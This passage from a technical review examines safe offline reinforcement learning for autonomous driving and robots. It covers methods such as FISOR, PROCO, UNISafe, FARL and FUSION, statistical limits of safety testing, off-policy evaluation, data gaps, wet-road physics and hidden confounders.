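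$$\frac{0.125\,u}{0.125\,u + 0.781\,(1-u)} = 0.03, \qquad \text{so} \quad u \approx 0.16.$$

The same calculation gives about 14 per cent for DroneRun and 26 per cent for AntCircle. Every unsafe step belongs to an episode with a violation, so at least 16 per cent of CarCircle episodes contained a violation if all episodes were equally long. Yet FOCAL's normalised cost on CarCircle is 0.00 in the main table, perhaps because the check used a different trained policy. On AntCircle, FOCAL passes with a normalised cost of 0.76, even though about a quarter of its steps had a violation present or still to come.

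### Differences between training runs

In the benchmark, a method counts as safe if its average cost over several trained policies is within the limit, but a company would put only one policy on the road. On Walker2d, for example, FISOR's average normalised cost was 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.59 across three runs. If all three costs had been within the limit of 1, an average of 0.97 would mean a standard deviation of at most about 0.05. So at least one of the three policies must have exceeded the limit, although the table lists FISOR as safe on this task.

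The same reasoning shows that at least one FISOR policy failed on CarGoal1, where the average cost was 0.83 and the deviation was 0.57. This case is less certain because the two figures may come from different sets of runs. At least one FOCAL run failed on each of five tasks: CarButton2, CarGoal2 and three of the MetaDrive tasks. On CarGoal2, FOCAL's average cost was 0.65 and its deviation was 1.10. These are minimum counts, since a run can fail without producing such a large deviation.

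Three training runs are too few to estimate reliably how often training fails. Even if all three produce a safe policy, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 63 per cent. With five runs, the number used in EpiFlow's tests, the same bound is 45 per cent.

### What 60 episodes can establish

Suppose that a policy violates the constraint in a fraction $p$ of episodes, independently of one another. The probability of seeing no violation in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 0.05:

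$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Episodes, all without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 (one policy in Zheng and colleagues' tests) | 13.9% |
| 60 (their three policies together) | 4.9% |
| 500 | 0.60% |
| 2,500 | 0.12% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Even the best possible result in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, 60 episodes without a violation, is compatible with a violation in about one episode in 20. That bound applies to the average rate of the three policies. Each policy has only 20 episodes, so the bound for any one of them is nearly 14 per cent. Tayal and colleagues' larger test gives a bound of 0.60 per cent for one policy with no violations from all 500 starting states. If each of the five policies ran from all 500, the bound on their average rate would be 0.12 per cent. It would apply only to starting states like those they sampled,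 which were all safe.

To show that a policy violates the constraint in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, a tester would need 29,956 episodes without a violation. If one violation occurred, the tester would need about 47,400 episodes in total. At the speeds that FOCAL's developers measured on Walker2d, 29,956 episodes of 1,000 steps would take about 12 hours for FOCAL and six days for FISOR on one graphics card, and several cards could share the work. Researchers could therefore run a test of this size in a simulator on at least a few tasks.

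Small samples also make the average cost unreliable when violations are rare but severe. Suppose a policy has no violations in 95 per cent of episodes and a cost of 300 in the other 5 per cent. Its true average is 15, which exceeds a limit of 10. In a test of 60 episodes, the benchmark would still class it as safe if no more than two episodes have violations, which happens about 42 per cent of the time.

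### Choosing settings without a simulator

Researchers usually choose each method's settings by running the policies in the simulator, which someone with only logs can't do. Tayal and colleagues tried five weights for the penalty that keeps EpiFlow's value estimate below its bound, compared the resulting rewards and costs, and chose 0.25. They also used test results to choose the expectile, 0.9. FOCAL's developers chose 16 candidate actions after testing four numbers on five benchmark tasks, and the number strongly affected reward on Hopper.

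FISOR also depends on such tests, although less obviously. Zheng and colleagues needed only the logs to check that a violation value of 25 kept the average hazard estimate near zero, but they presumably had to run policies to see that the method works best at that setting.

The resulting bias is probably modest, because FISOR and FOCAL each use one group of settings for all of their main benchmark tasks, and nobody could tune one group closely to 26 different tasks. A company could do something similar by choosing its settings on simulated tasks and applying them unchanged to its own logs. How well this works depends on how closely the simulated tasks resemble the real one, particularly in how often the recorded drivers chose the safe option.

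The usual alternative is *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates from the logs what a new policy would do. The most direct version reweights each recorded drive by how much more likely the new policy would have been to choose its actions:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The weighted average of the recorded costs is then an unbiased estimate of the new policy's cost, provided that we know $\pi_\beta$ and the drivers could have taken every action that $\pi$ would. But a product of many ratios varies enormously. Suppose each ratio averages 1 with a standard deviation of only 0.1, independently at each step. The average of $w^2$ over 1,000 steps is then $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. Dividing the number of drives by this figure gives the usual approximation to how many unweighted drives would be equally informative. MetaDrive has about 1,000 recorded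 drives per task, which would be equivalent to about 0.05 of an unweighted drive. We would therefore learn practically nothing from the logs about the new policy's average cost, even though the policy differs only slightly from the drivers at each step.

Another version avoids the product by training a new cost critic for the finished policy, but this critic has to estimate costs for the actions that the policy would choose, so it is subject to the extrapolation errors that the evaluation was supposed to detect. Kim and colleagues' corrected visitation ratios also avoid the long product, but they can't assign a cost to states missing from the logs. If the company compares ten groups of settings by any of these estimates and picks the one that looks safest, it will tend to pick one whose cost the estimate understates, just as a search over ten unsafe actions does.

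Off-policy evaluation could still help to rule out bad settings when the candidate policies stay close to the data, but it can't certify that violations are rare. Even if a policy copied the drivers exactly, the only evidence for its safety would be their record, and 1,000 drives without a crash give an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the crash rate per drive.

Logs do allow one easy check of the hazard critic. If the critic classes a state as infeasible but a recorded driver continued from it without any violation, the critic is wrong about that state, at least in a deterministic environment. The company can hold back some of its recordings and count these cases. This would reveal excessive caution, but not the more dangerous mistake of accepting an action that nobody tried.

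### Tests on physical systems

The tests of FISOR, FOCAL and Tayal and colleagues' method took place in simulators. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier offline work on combustion in thermal power plants as a practical application, but they did not test FISOR on such a system. Jiang and colleagues ran tests with a real vehicle, but only their hazard estimate came from recordings, so those tests are not evidence for a policy trained entirely offline.

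A physical test large enough to establish a low violation rate would also take a long time. One car making 20 trips a day would need about four years to complete 29,956 trips, and the company would have to restart the count if it changed the policy.

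## What goes wrong when the data are thin or the world has changed?

The DSRL tests train every method on a large dataset with many violations, then run the policy in the simulator that produced the data. A company's driving dataset may be far smaller and contain almost no crashes, and the roads may change after the data are collected.

### A tenth of the data

Zheng and colleagues retrained FISOR and the stronger comparison methods on half and then a tenth of the benchmark data. With a tenth, all the comparison methods failed badly. FISOR still met the cost limit, although it was a little less safe than with the full data. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training its critics and policy separately, but they warn that limited data could still hurt FISOR's performance.

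A tenth of a benchmark dataset is still fairly large. MetaDrive has about 1,000 recorded drives per task, so a tenth would be 100 drives and up to 100,000 steps. The smaller dataset mainly loses rare manoeuvres. If 20 of the 1,000 drives contain an escape from a particular danger, a random tenth has a 12 per cent chance of missing them all, and if only five do, the chance is 59 per cent.

Removing data at random also leaves the proportion of safe and unsafe steps roughly unchanged. Careful drivers produce logs with a very different proportion, and that difference matters more than having less data.

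### Logs without accidents

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies logs with few or no violations. In one example, a supervisor stops a robot whenever it is about to hit something. The robot's momentum would have caused a collision a moment later, so the last recorded state is infeasible. Nothing in the logs shows this, because that state breaks no rule.

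FISOR's hazard critic can learn nothing about danger from such logs. The violation signal $h$ is $-1$ at every recorded state, so the update becomes

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow -0.01 + 0.99\max\{-1,\ V_h(s')\},$$

and its only solution is $-1$ for every recorded state and action. FISOR then excludes no actions, and when it picks the safest of 16 samples it is mostly comparing small errors in the network. It becomes an ordinary offline method that maximises reward near the data.

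Xue and colleagues tested this on 17 SafetyGymnasium tasks by deleting the unsafe data. The table compares their results on the six tasks that use a car robot with Zheng and colleagues' original results. Both groups used a cost limit of 10.

| Task | Reward, full logs | Cost, full logs | Reward, violations deleted | Cost, violations deleted | Reward, with PROCO | Cost, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
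| CarButton1 | −0.02 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 28.01 | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| CarButton2 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 25.96 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| CarPush2 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 8.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 4.10 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 14.56 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

When the violations were removed from the training data, FISOR's reward and cost both rose on every task, as one would expect from a method that had lost its hazard estimate. Its normalised cost averaged 10.70 over all 17 tasks, or about 107 units per episode, and exceeded the limit on every task. Plain imitation of the same logs had an average normalised cost of 4.44.

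Restoring a few violations to the dataset is not always enough to fix this. When Xue and colleagues put back a tenth of the unsafe data, FISOR's average cost was still about 7, whichever tenth they chose. The cost fell to almost zero on HalfCheetahVelocity, where the rule is a speed limit, but stayed above 15 on CarButton1. A speed limit depends on one quantity that the robot observes directly, so a critic probably needs fewer examples to learn it than to learn about obstacles in changing positions.

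FISOR apparently tolerates the loss of 90 per cent of all the data better than the loss of 90 per cent of the violations, although the two research groups may have used different tasks.

### How PROCO generates violations

Xue and colleagues' remedy, PROCO, adds a written description of the hazard. A large language model turns the description into a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The researchers instruct the model to make the program cautious, so that it also labels states close to a violation as unsafe.

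PROCO checks that the program flags all of 100 real unsafe samples and between 10 and 30 per cent of the steps in the safe logs. If either check fails, the language model gets the result and tries again, up to ten times. In one task, the description said that being within 0.3 metres of a hazard was unsafe. The first program flagged only 2 per cent of safe steps. The second widened the distance to 0.6 metres and flagged 40 per cent, and the third and last used 0.45 metres.

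PROCO also trains seven models of the robot's motion on the logs and keeps the five that predict best. Starting from recorded states, it takes the current policy's action, adds noise, and uses the models to predict the next state. It keeps only the predictions that the program labels unsafe. The hazard critic trains on these and on the relabelled logs with FISOR's usual update, except that for generated steps $V_h(s')$ is the highest value among the five models' predicted next states. The reward critic and the policy still train only on recorded steps, so the policy can't learn an impossible manoeuvre from errors in the models.

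The main experiments predict only one step ahead. Xue and colleagues explain why short predictions help with a lower bound on the hazard estimate for an infeasible state. If the violation is $t$ steps away, the estimate is at least

$$(1-\gamma^t)h_{\min} + \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[h(s_t)] - \gamma^t\,t\,K\delta,$$

where $\delta$ limits the models' error per step and $K$ measures how strongly such errors affect the expected violation. With FISOR's values of $-1$ and 25 for $h$, $K$ can be as large as 26. If $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is positive for a certain violation up to 19 steps away and negative from 20 steps onwards. Widening the danger zone brings the nearest "violation" closer, which is the reason for asking for a cautious program.

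With PROCO, FISOR's average cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60, and it met the cost limit on 15 of the 17 tasks. The number of tasks on which the limit was met rose from two to eight for LSPC and from one to 12 for CAPS. But FISOR's average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and was below 0.1 on seven of the 15 tasks where it met the limit. Some of the low reward is due to the tasks themselves, since FISOR's reward on the two CarButton tasks was near zero even with the full logs.

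Most of the improvement seems to come from having any description of the hazard. When Xue and colleagues used the program only to relabel the logs, without generating any violations, the average cost fell to 1.27. When they used it only on generated steps, the cost was 1.01. Checking the program also mattered, because the cost was 1.45 without any rounds of feedback.

PROCO therefore works only if someone can describe the hazard in advance and the state contains the quantities in that description. A rule such as "stay out of ditches" would not help a car whose sensors can't distinguish a ditch from firm grass. The motion models must also be accurate just outside the recorded behaviour. One of the supporting theorems assumes that the true motion is always among the models' predictions, which Xue and colleagues admit is rarely the case. They also find that PROCO almost never classifies a state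 as safe if FISOR's critic, trained with many unsafe samples, classifies it as unsafe. But that critic is also an estimate, so the agreement doesn't show that either is right.

### States missing from the training data

A policy can also fail because its network chooses bad actions in states it never trained on, even if the critics are accurate. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) found that offline policies were often limited more by how they generalised to test-time states outside the data than by how well they had learned to act in recorded states. Researchers had usually blamed poor value estimates for disappointing results. The paper also reports that weighted behaviour cloning, which FISOR uses, often made poor use of the critic compared with following its gradient while staying close to the data.

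In experiments on reward, they found that data covering a wide range of situations could help even when the recorded behaviour was mediocre. They recommended such data, which is awkward for safety because a fleet of careful drivers records good behaviour in a narrow range of situations.

Xue and colleagues give a later example with an ant robot that must run around a circle without crossing a boundary on either side. Trained on data without violations, FISOR's policy left the region the logs covered and often crossed the boundary. With PROCO, the policy stayed within that region and had no violations. Part of the problem was clearly that the hazard critic had no violations to learn from, so the test doesn't isolate the policy network's own failure to generalise.

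The imitation result is similarly hard to interpret. Behaviour cloning exceeded the limit on all 17 tasks, although its training data contained no violations. It may have drifted into unfamiliar states. It may also have copied the recorded drivers' approach to an accident, because the logs still included infeasible states from just before the deleted violations. Starting the policy from recorded feasible states in one test and from new ones in another would help distinguish these explanations.

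### The same car on a wet road

More data and better generalisation may not help if the environment itself changes. A car travelling at speed $v$ on a road with friction coefficient $\mu$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

to stop, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². From 20 m/s (72 km/h), that is about 25 metres on a dry road with $\mu = 0.8$ and 51 metres on a wet one with $\mu = 0.4$. Suppose the car is 30 metres from an obstacle and has no room to steer around it. On the dry road the state is feasible, with 5 metres to spare. On the wet road it is infeasible, and even under full braking the car hits the obstacle at about 12.8 m/s, or 46 km/h.

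If the state contains only speed and distance, the hazard critic returns the same estimate for wet and dry roads whenever those two values match. When all the logs come from dry roads, that estimate is correct for the logs but wrong for the wet road, and fitting the critic more accurately to the logs would not correct it.

If the logs recorded friction, the critic could produce different estimates for dry and wet roads, but it could learn the correct wet-road estimate only from logs that include wet roads. If the logs included a few wet drives but didn't record friction, the critic would average over dry and wet outcomes, as it does with random crashes, and the estimate would stay negative if the share of wet drives were small enough.

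Benchmark scores give little indication of how often this would cause violations. Zheng and colleagues say that disturbances can be challenging for FISOR and may affect its networks' estimates, but they didn't measure the effect. Xue and colleagues removed some of the data but didn't change the simulator. Neither group reports constraint violations under altered friction, sensor noise or observations manipulated by an adversary. Researchers have tested FUSION, a driving method that uses causal representations, in denser traffic, but that is a different kind of change from altered friction.

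A simple simulator test of the braking example would be to halve the friction, keep the trained policy unchanged, and count violations separately for starting states that are feasible on both roads and those feasible only on the dry one. Violations from the second group are unavoidable on the slippery road, so counting the two groups together would make the policy look worse than it is.

### Penalising unfamiliar states during training

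Some methods try to keep a policy away from states where its estimates are unreliable. GORMPO, which Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, does so during training. Like PROCO, it uses a learned model to generate extra steps, but it has no cost signal. Instead, it lowers the reward of generated steps that look unlike the data:

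$$\tilde r = \hat r - \lambda\tanh\big(\max\{b - \log p(s',a),\ 0\}\big).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $p(s',a)$ is the estimated density of the next state and action in the logs, $b$ is a threshold, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, a step whose log density is 0.5 below the threshold loses 0.46, and one that is 3 below loses 0.995. The penalty can't exceed $\lambda$, so a very unfamiliar step can still score well if its predicted reward is high enough.

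Tumay and colleagues prove that the true return of any policy is at least its penalised return in the model, minus

$$\frac{\gamma c\,\epsilon_{\text{approx}} + \lambda\,\epsilon_{\text{density}} + \epsilon_{\text{reward}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The three $\epsilon$ terms bound errors in the motion model, the log density and the reward, and $c$ is the largest possible return. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 in the log density lowers the guarantee by $10\lambda$. The proof assumes that this error is bounded for every possible state and action. A density of zero has no finite logarithm, so the proof, like those for CPQ and FASP, doesn't cover a swerve that no driver would make.

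The tests included hospital records of patients with failing hearts, where the task was to reduce the support from a heart pump while keeping the patient stable. Few recorded patients had received too little support, so the records contained little data on the dangerous region, as in careful drivers' logs. The version with the most accurate detector of unfamiliar data earned the highest reward of the five GORMPO versions and changed the pump level least abruptly. No method was best on all the clinical measures, and the policies ran only on a simulated patient.

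On a simulated running robot, the best penalty raised the underlying method's score from 63.7 to 89.9. These results are reward and clinical scores, which don't measure how often a policy would break a safety constraint. Tumay and colleagues also needed to run policies in a simulator for 100 episodes to choose $\lambda$.

### Treating uncertainty as danger

Unlike a penalty during training, a *safety filter* can intervene while the car is moving. It checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built a filter called UNISafe for robots with cameras. It uses a *world model*, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, $z$, and predicts how those numbers change after an action.

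A world model may make badly wrong predictions about situations missing from its training data. In one test, a simulated car had to avoid a purple rectangle, but no car in the recorded data had ever entered it. The world model predicted that a car driving into the rectangle would suddenly reappear in a safe place. A safety estimate based on that prediction would have rated the manoeuvre as safe.

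UNISafe therefore counts an uncertain prediction as a failure. It trains several models to predict the next $z$ and measures how much they disagree:

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k).$$

Here $f_k$ is the probability distribution that model $k$ predicts, and $H$ is a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the models predict the same wide spread, the two terms cancel and $u$ is zero, because the outcome is random but the models agree on how random. If each makes a confident but different prediction, $u$ is large. The safety margin is then

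$$\min\{\ell(z),\ k(u_{\max}-u)\},$$

where $\ell(z)$ is negative for a known failure and $k$ is a positive constant. Once $u$ exceeds $u_{\max}$, the margin is negative and the step counts as a crash.

UNISafe uses this margin in a reachability calculation like the one FISOR uses for hazard, but with the opposite sign. The filter therefore avoids both unfamiliar situations and states from which the robot could no longer avoid reaching one. It trains entirely on recorded data, but it can supervise a policy from any source.

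Seo and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They started from 1,000 random positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and low density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
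| Known failures and total variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Known failures and disagreement (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Counting uncertainty as failure cut the failure rate from 30 to 20 per cent and slightly raised the success rate, but 20 per cent is still far too high for most safety-critical uses. The filter based on total variance, which also reacts to ordinary randomness, had the fewest failures, but it replaced half the actions and often prevented the robot from finishing.

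Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. The training data had 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter that guarded only against recorded failures. This is evidence from hardware, but 50 replays are a small sample, and the replayed actions did not adapt to the filter's interventions as a live policy would.

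### When the detector fails

All of this depends on recognising unfamiliar states, which detectors can fail to do. Tumay and colleagues tested whether five density models could distinguish recorded data from the same data with shifted noise added. The models' ranking changed from one dataset to another. On the simulated robots, a diffusion model gave familiar and unfamiliar data nearly the same density, while a neural ODE flagged nearly all the unfamiliar samples but also rejected about half the familiar ones. Shifted noise may also be easier to spot than a real danger, such as an ordinary-looking junction with one car coming too fast.

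A world model may predict a familiar state after an unfamiliar action, as it did for the purple rectangle, so a detector that checks only the predicted state can miss that the action was unfamiliar. In the simulated car test where the data contained no failures, the safety estimate built with such a detector recognised 56 per cent of unsafe states. Checking the state and action together raised this to 87 per cent, and using UNISafe's disagreement measure raised it to 95 per cent.

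The threshold matters as much as the detector. When Seo and colleagues raised UNISafe's threshold by 0.3, the share of unsafe states it detected fell from 95 to 43 per cent. They calibrated the threshold on held-out recordings. This guarantees that at least a chosen share of new drives from the same source will stay below the threshold for at least a chosen share of their steps. If both shares are 95 per cent, most 1,000-step drives will have no more than 50 false alarms. The guarantee doesn't cover how many dangerous steps the detector misses, because the held-out recordings contain no examples of unfamiliar danger.

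On the wet road, probably none of these detectors would help in time. A speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 30 metres are common in the logs, so their density is high. Models trained only on dry roads would all predict a stop within 25 metres, so their predictions would agree. A different detector could compare the predicted speed with the measured speed once the car starts braking. After a tenth of a second, the car would be doing 19.6 m/s instead of the expected 19.2. That difference might reveal the change within a few steps, but the car needed 51 metres to stop and had only 30 when it started braking. The warning could still help at the next obstacle. Seo and colleagues state that UNISafe assumes no unknown disturbances during operation, which excludes this case.

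Better detection doesn't always produce a better policy either. On a simulated hopping robot, Tumay and colleagues found that a model called RealNVP was the best detector, but a diffusion model that detected poorly produced a better policy, scoring 113.0 compared with 95.5. They suggest that the diffusion model gave such low densities that almost every generated step received the full penalty. Since recorded steps carried no penalty, this would have kept the policy close to the data. On a walking robot, by contrast, the neural ODE penalty lowered the average score from 116.0 to 49.2.

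Avoiding untried actions can itself be dangerous. In the icy version of the ladder example, the grass verge may be the only way out, but a filter that treats every untried action as a crash gives no basis for choosing the verge over the ladder.

### Correcting the policy after deployment

Zheng and colleagues suggest extending FISOR with further training after deployment. This gives up the main protection of offline learning, because the policy again learns by trial and error and can cause accidents while it does. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) try to limit these accidents for robot arms with a method called FARL.

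FARL starts with three kinds of demonstration. Successful ones train a task policy, and demonstrations of escaping from near-failures train a separate recovery policy. A world model learns from the successes and from recorded failures. Once the robot is running, the world model looks a few steps ahead and estimates

$$C_H = \sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\,\Pr(\text{violation at step } i).$$

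If $C_H$ is above a limit, the robot takes the recovery policy's action instead. The task policy keeps learning from the results, while the recovery policy and the world model stay fixed, partly because there is too little failure data to update them safely.

Li and colleagues tested FARL on a real robot arm that pushed fragile objects, avoided a moving obstacle and played a simple form of football. They report that it reduced failures requiring human help by 73.1 per cent and improved task performance by 11.3 per cent on average. About 27 failures therefore remained for every 100 without FARL. That is tolerable when a failure means a broken glass in a laboratory, but a car company could not accept the same proportion of crashes.

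They also prove that replacing risky actions speeds up learning if the recovery policy nearly always finds a safe action and safe actions earn more reward than risky ones. Either condition can fail in driving, because no recovery action is safe in an infeasible state, and pulling out into a small gap is risky but often saves time.

FARL's fixed world model is also a weakness when the environment changes. On a wet road, the task policy could gradually learn to brake earlier. But a world model trained on dry roads would still predict that 30 metres is enough to stop from 20 m/s, so FARL would not switch to the recovery policy until the car was much too close to stop in time.

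## Do causal representations keep a policy safe when the environment changes?

Braking works less well on the wet road than it did in the logs. But if the drivers reacted to something the sensors missed, the logs can also be misleading about how well braking worked on the roads where the company recorded them.

### A pedestrian missing from the logs

Suppose cars often pass a parked van, and in 10 per cent of cases a pedestrian is about to step out from behind it. The drivers can usually tell, perhaps because they see feet under the van, but the recorded state contains nothing about it. They brake in 90 per cent of the cases with a pedestrian and in 10 per cent of the others. Collisions happen only when a pedestrian is there, with a probability of 10 per cent if the driver brakes and 50 per cent if not. On average, 10,000 passes look like this:

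| | Braked | Collisions after braking | Did not brake | Collisions after not braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 900 | 90 | 100 | 50 |
| No pedestrian | 900 | 0 | 8,100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,800 | 90 (5%) | 8,200 | 50 (0.6%) |

A car that always braked would collide in 1 per cent of passes, and a car that never braked would collide in 5 per cent. But the logs contain only the totals, in which braking looks about eight times as dangerous as not braking.

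The pedestrian is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded variable that affects both the action and its outcome. It creates a *spurious correlation* between braking and collisions, which means that the two occur together without braking being the cause. To find out what braking does, we have to consider an *intervention*, in which something sets the action regardless of what would normally have determined it. A trained policy intervenes in this sense, because it can't see the pedestrian. In the notation of da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, applied here to cost, the difference is

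$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid s, a] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[c \mid s,a,u]\,P(u \mid s,a), \qquad \mathbb{E}[c \mid s, \mathrm{do}(a)] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[c \mid s,a,u]\,P(u \mid s),$$

where $u$ is the hidden variable and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an intervention. A pedestrian was there in half of the passes where drivers braked, so the left-hand formula gives a collision risk of $0.5 \times 0.1 = 5$ per cent. The right-hand formula uses the share of pedestrians in all passes and gives $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$ per cent.

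A *structural causal model* makes this precise by writing each variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. In the example, leaving out the noise, the driver's action is $a = f_A(s,u)$ and the next state is $s' = f_S(s,a,u)$. An intervention replaces $f_A$ with the new policy and leaves $f_S$ unchanged. A program that learns by trial and error chooses its own actions, so its data come from interventions. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a program that learns from passive observation does not control how its data are generated.

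None of the earlier safeguards would catch this problem. Both actions are common in the logs, so a divergence bound permits either one, and a detector of unfamiliar actions doesn't flag them. Even plain imitation fails, because a policy that copies how often the drivers brake overall will brake in 18 per cent of passes, whether or not there is a pedestrian. It collides in 4.3 per cent of passes, compared with 1.4 per cent for the drivers.

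FISOR would do even worse. With its usual settings, it classifies an action that can lead straight to a crash as safe if the recorded crash rate is below about 3.9 per cent. It would therefore classify not braking, with a recorded rate of 0.6 per cent, as safe and braking, at 5 per cent, as unsafe. The true risks would reverse both classifications. The policy would then train only on the drivers who didn't brake, and more data would make this error more certain.

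The company can't tell from its logs whether a person standing behind the van makes both braking and collisions more likely, or whether nobody is there and braking causes collisions because other cars hit the stopping car from behind. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) describes the absence of hidden confounders as a common assumption that offline data can't verify and that often fails in practice. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of unrecorded weather or road conditions, which affect both when drivers brake and how likely an accident is.

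A causal representation does not solve this problem by itself. It is computed from the recorded state, so it can drop a variable but can't restore a missing one. It mainly helps with a different kind of spurious correlation, where the state includes something irrelevant, such as the scenery, that happened to coincide with safe driving in the logs.

### How FUSION works

*Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduces FUSION, which combines a causal representation with a cost limit. FUSION treats driving as a *constrained contextual decision process*. A context, such as the road layout or traffic density, determines the transition function, while the reward and cost functions stay the same across contexts. As usual, the policy should earn as much reward as possible within a cost limit, but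 it should also meet that limit in contexts missing from the training data.

Like the Constrained Decision Transformer, FUSION uses a transformer that predicts actions from recent steps and from labels for the reward and cost still to come. Its state consists of navigation data, 240 laser distance readings and a bird's-eye image of the road. Lin and colleagues add two training tasks.

In the first, which they call a causal ensemble world model, the transformer also learns to predict everything else that comes next. It splits the prediction into

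$$p(R_t \mid \mathrm{pa})\; p(C_t \mid \mathrm{pa})\; p(a_{t+1} \mid \mathrm{pa}) \prod_i p(s^i_{t+1} \mid \mathrm{pa}),$$

where $R_t$ and $C_t$ are the reward and cost still to come, $s^i$ is one component of the state, and $\mathrm{pa}$ stands for the *parents*, or direct causes, of whichever variable the factor predicts. If each variable really depends only on its own causes, a change in one part of the environment should leave the other factors valid. Nobody gives FUSION a list of these causes. The transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each input contributes to a prediction, take the place of the causal graph.

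The other task trains the encoder that turns a state into a list of numbers. Two states are *bisimilar* if every action gives the same reward, the same cost and the same probabilities for the next state in both. A junction might be equivalent in this way with or without a billboard beside it. Exact matches are rare, so FUSION uses a distance:

$$d^\pi(s_1,s_2) = \mathbb{E}\Big[|r_1-r_2| + \lambda|c_1-c_2| + \gamma\,W_2(\hat p_1,\hat p_2)\Big].$$

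Here $r_i$, $c_i$ and $\hat p_i$ are the reward, the cost and the predicted distribution of next states when the car takes an action from $\pi$ in state $s_i$. $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The encoder $\phi$ then learns to place states at matching distances by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\left(\|\phi(s_1)-\phi(s_2)\|_1 - d^\pi(s_1,s_2)\right)^2\big].$$

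Lin and colleagues added the cost term to an earlier method. Suppose two states have equal rewards, costs of 0 and 0.5, and a distance of 0.1 between their predicted next states. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total distance is about 0.6. Without the cost term, it would be about 0.1, and the encoder would encode a safe state and a dangerous one almost identically.

In training, the program compares randomly paired steps from the logs, using whatever action each driver took. Two identical states can therefore get a distance above zero if one driver braked and the other didn't. The definition of bisimilar states avoids this by comparing the same action in both states, but logs seldom contain such pairs.

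Once the car is running, FUSION updates its labels more aggressively than the Constrained Decision Transformer. It predicts the reward $\hat R$ and cost $\hat C$ still to come from the present state, and then sets

$$R_t = \max\{\hat R,\ R_{t-1}-r_t\}, \qquad C_t = \min\{\hat C,\ C_{t-1}-c_t\}.$$

If 0.8 of the cost budget is left but the network predicts a cost of 0.3, the cost label drops to 0.3, so FUSION doesn't use up budget that it is predicted not to need. The cost label can never rise again, so one prediction that is too low makes it stricter for the rest of the drive. The reward label may still rise, and the two labels together may then describe a drive that never occurred in the data.

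### Tests in denser traffic

Lin and colleagues trained FUSION on 2,000 drives by simulated drivers of varying aggressiveness in MetaDrive, with over 400,000 steps on six kinds of road. The researchers then tested the policies in ordinary traffic and in traffic 1.5 times denser than in training, where the types of road section also differed. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road. The cost limit was 1 per drive. The last three rows of the table are versions of FUSION with something removed.

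| Method | Cost, same traffic | Success, same traffic | Cost, denser traffic | Success, denser traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSION | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.89 | 0.79 | 6.22 | 0.39 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 4.46 | 0.72 | 7.86 | 0.32 |
| CPQ | 1.05 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Imitation of safe drives only | 12.79 | 0.47 | 9.44 | 0.12 |
| FUSION with a shorter memory | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
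| FUSION without the world model | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| FUSION without bisimulation | 3.46 | 0.58 | 5.60 | 0.08 |

In denser traffic, FUSION was the only method compared that met the cost limit and reached its destination. CPQ also met the limit, but only by staying near the start. BCQ-Lagrangian is the most informative comparison because it met the limit in ordinary traffic but far exceeded it in denser traffic.

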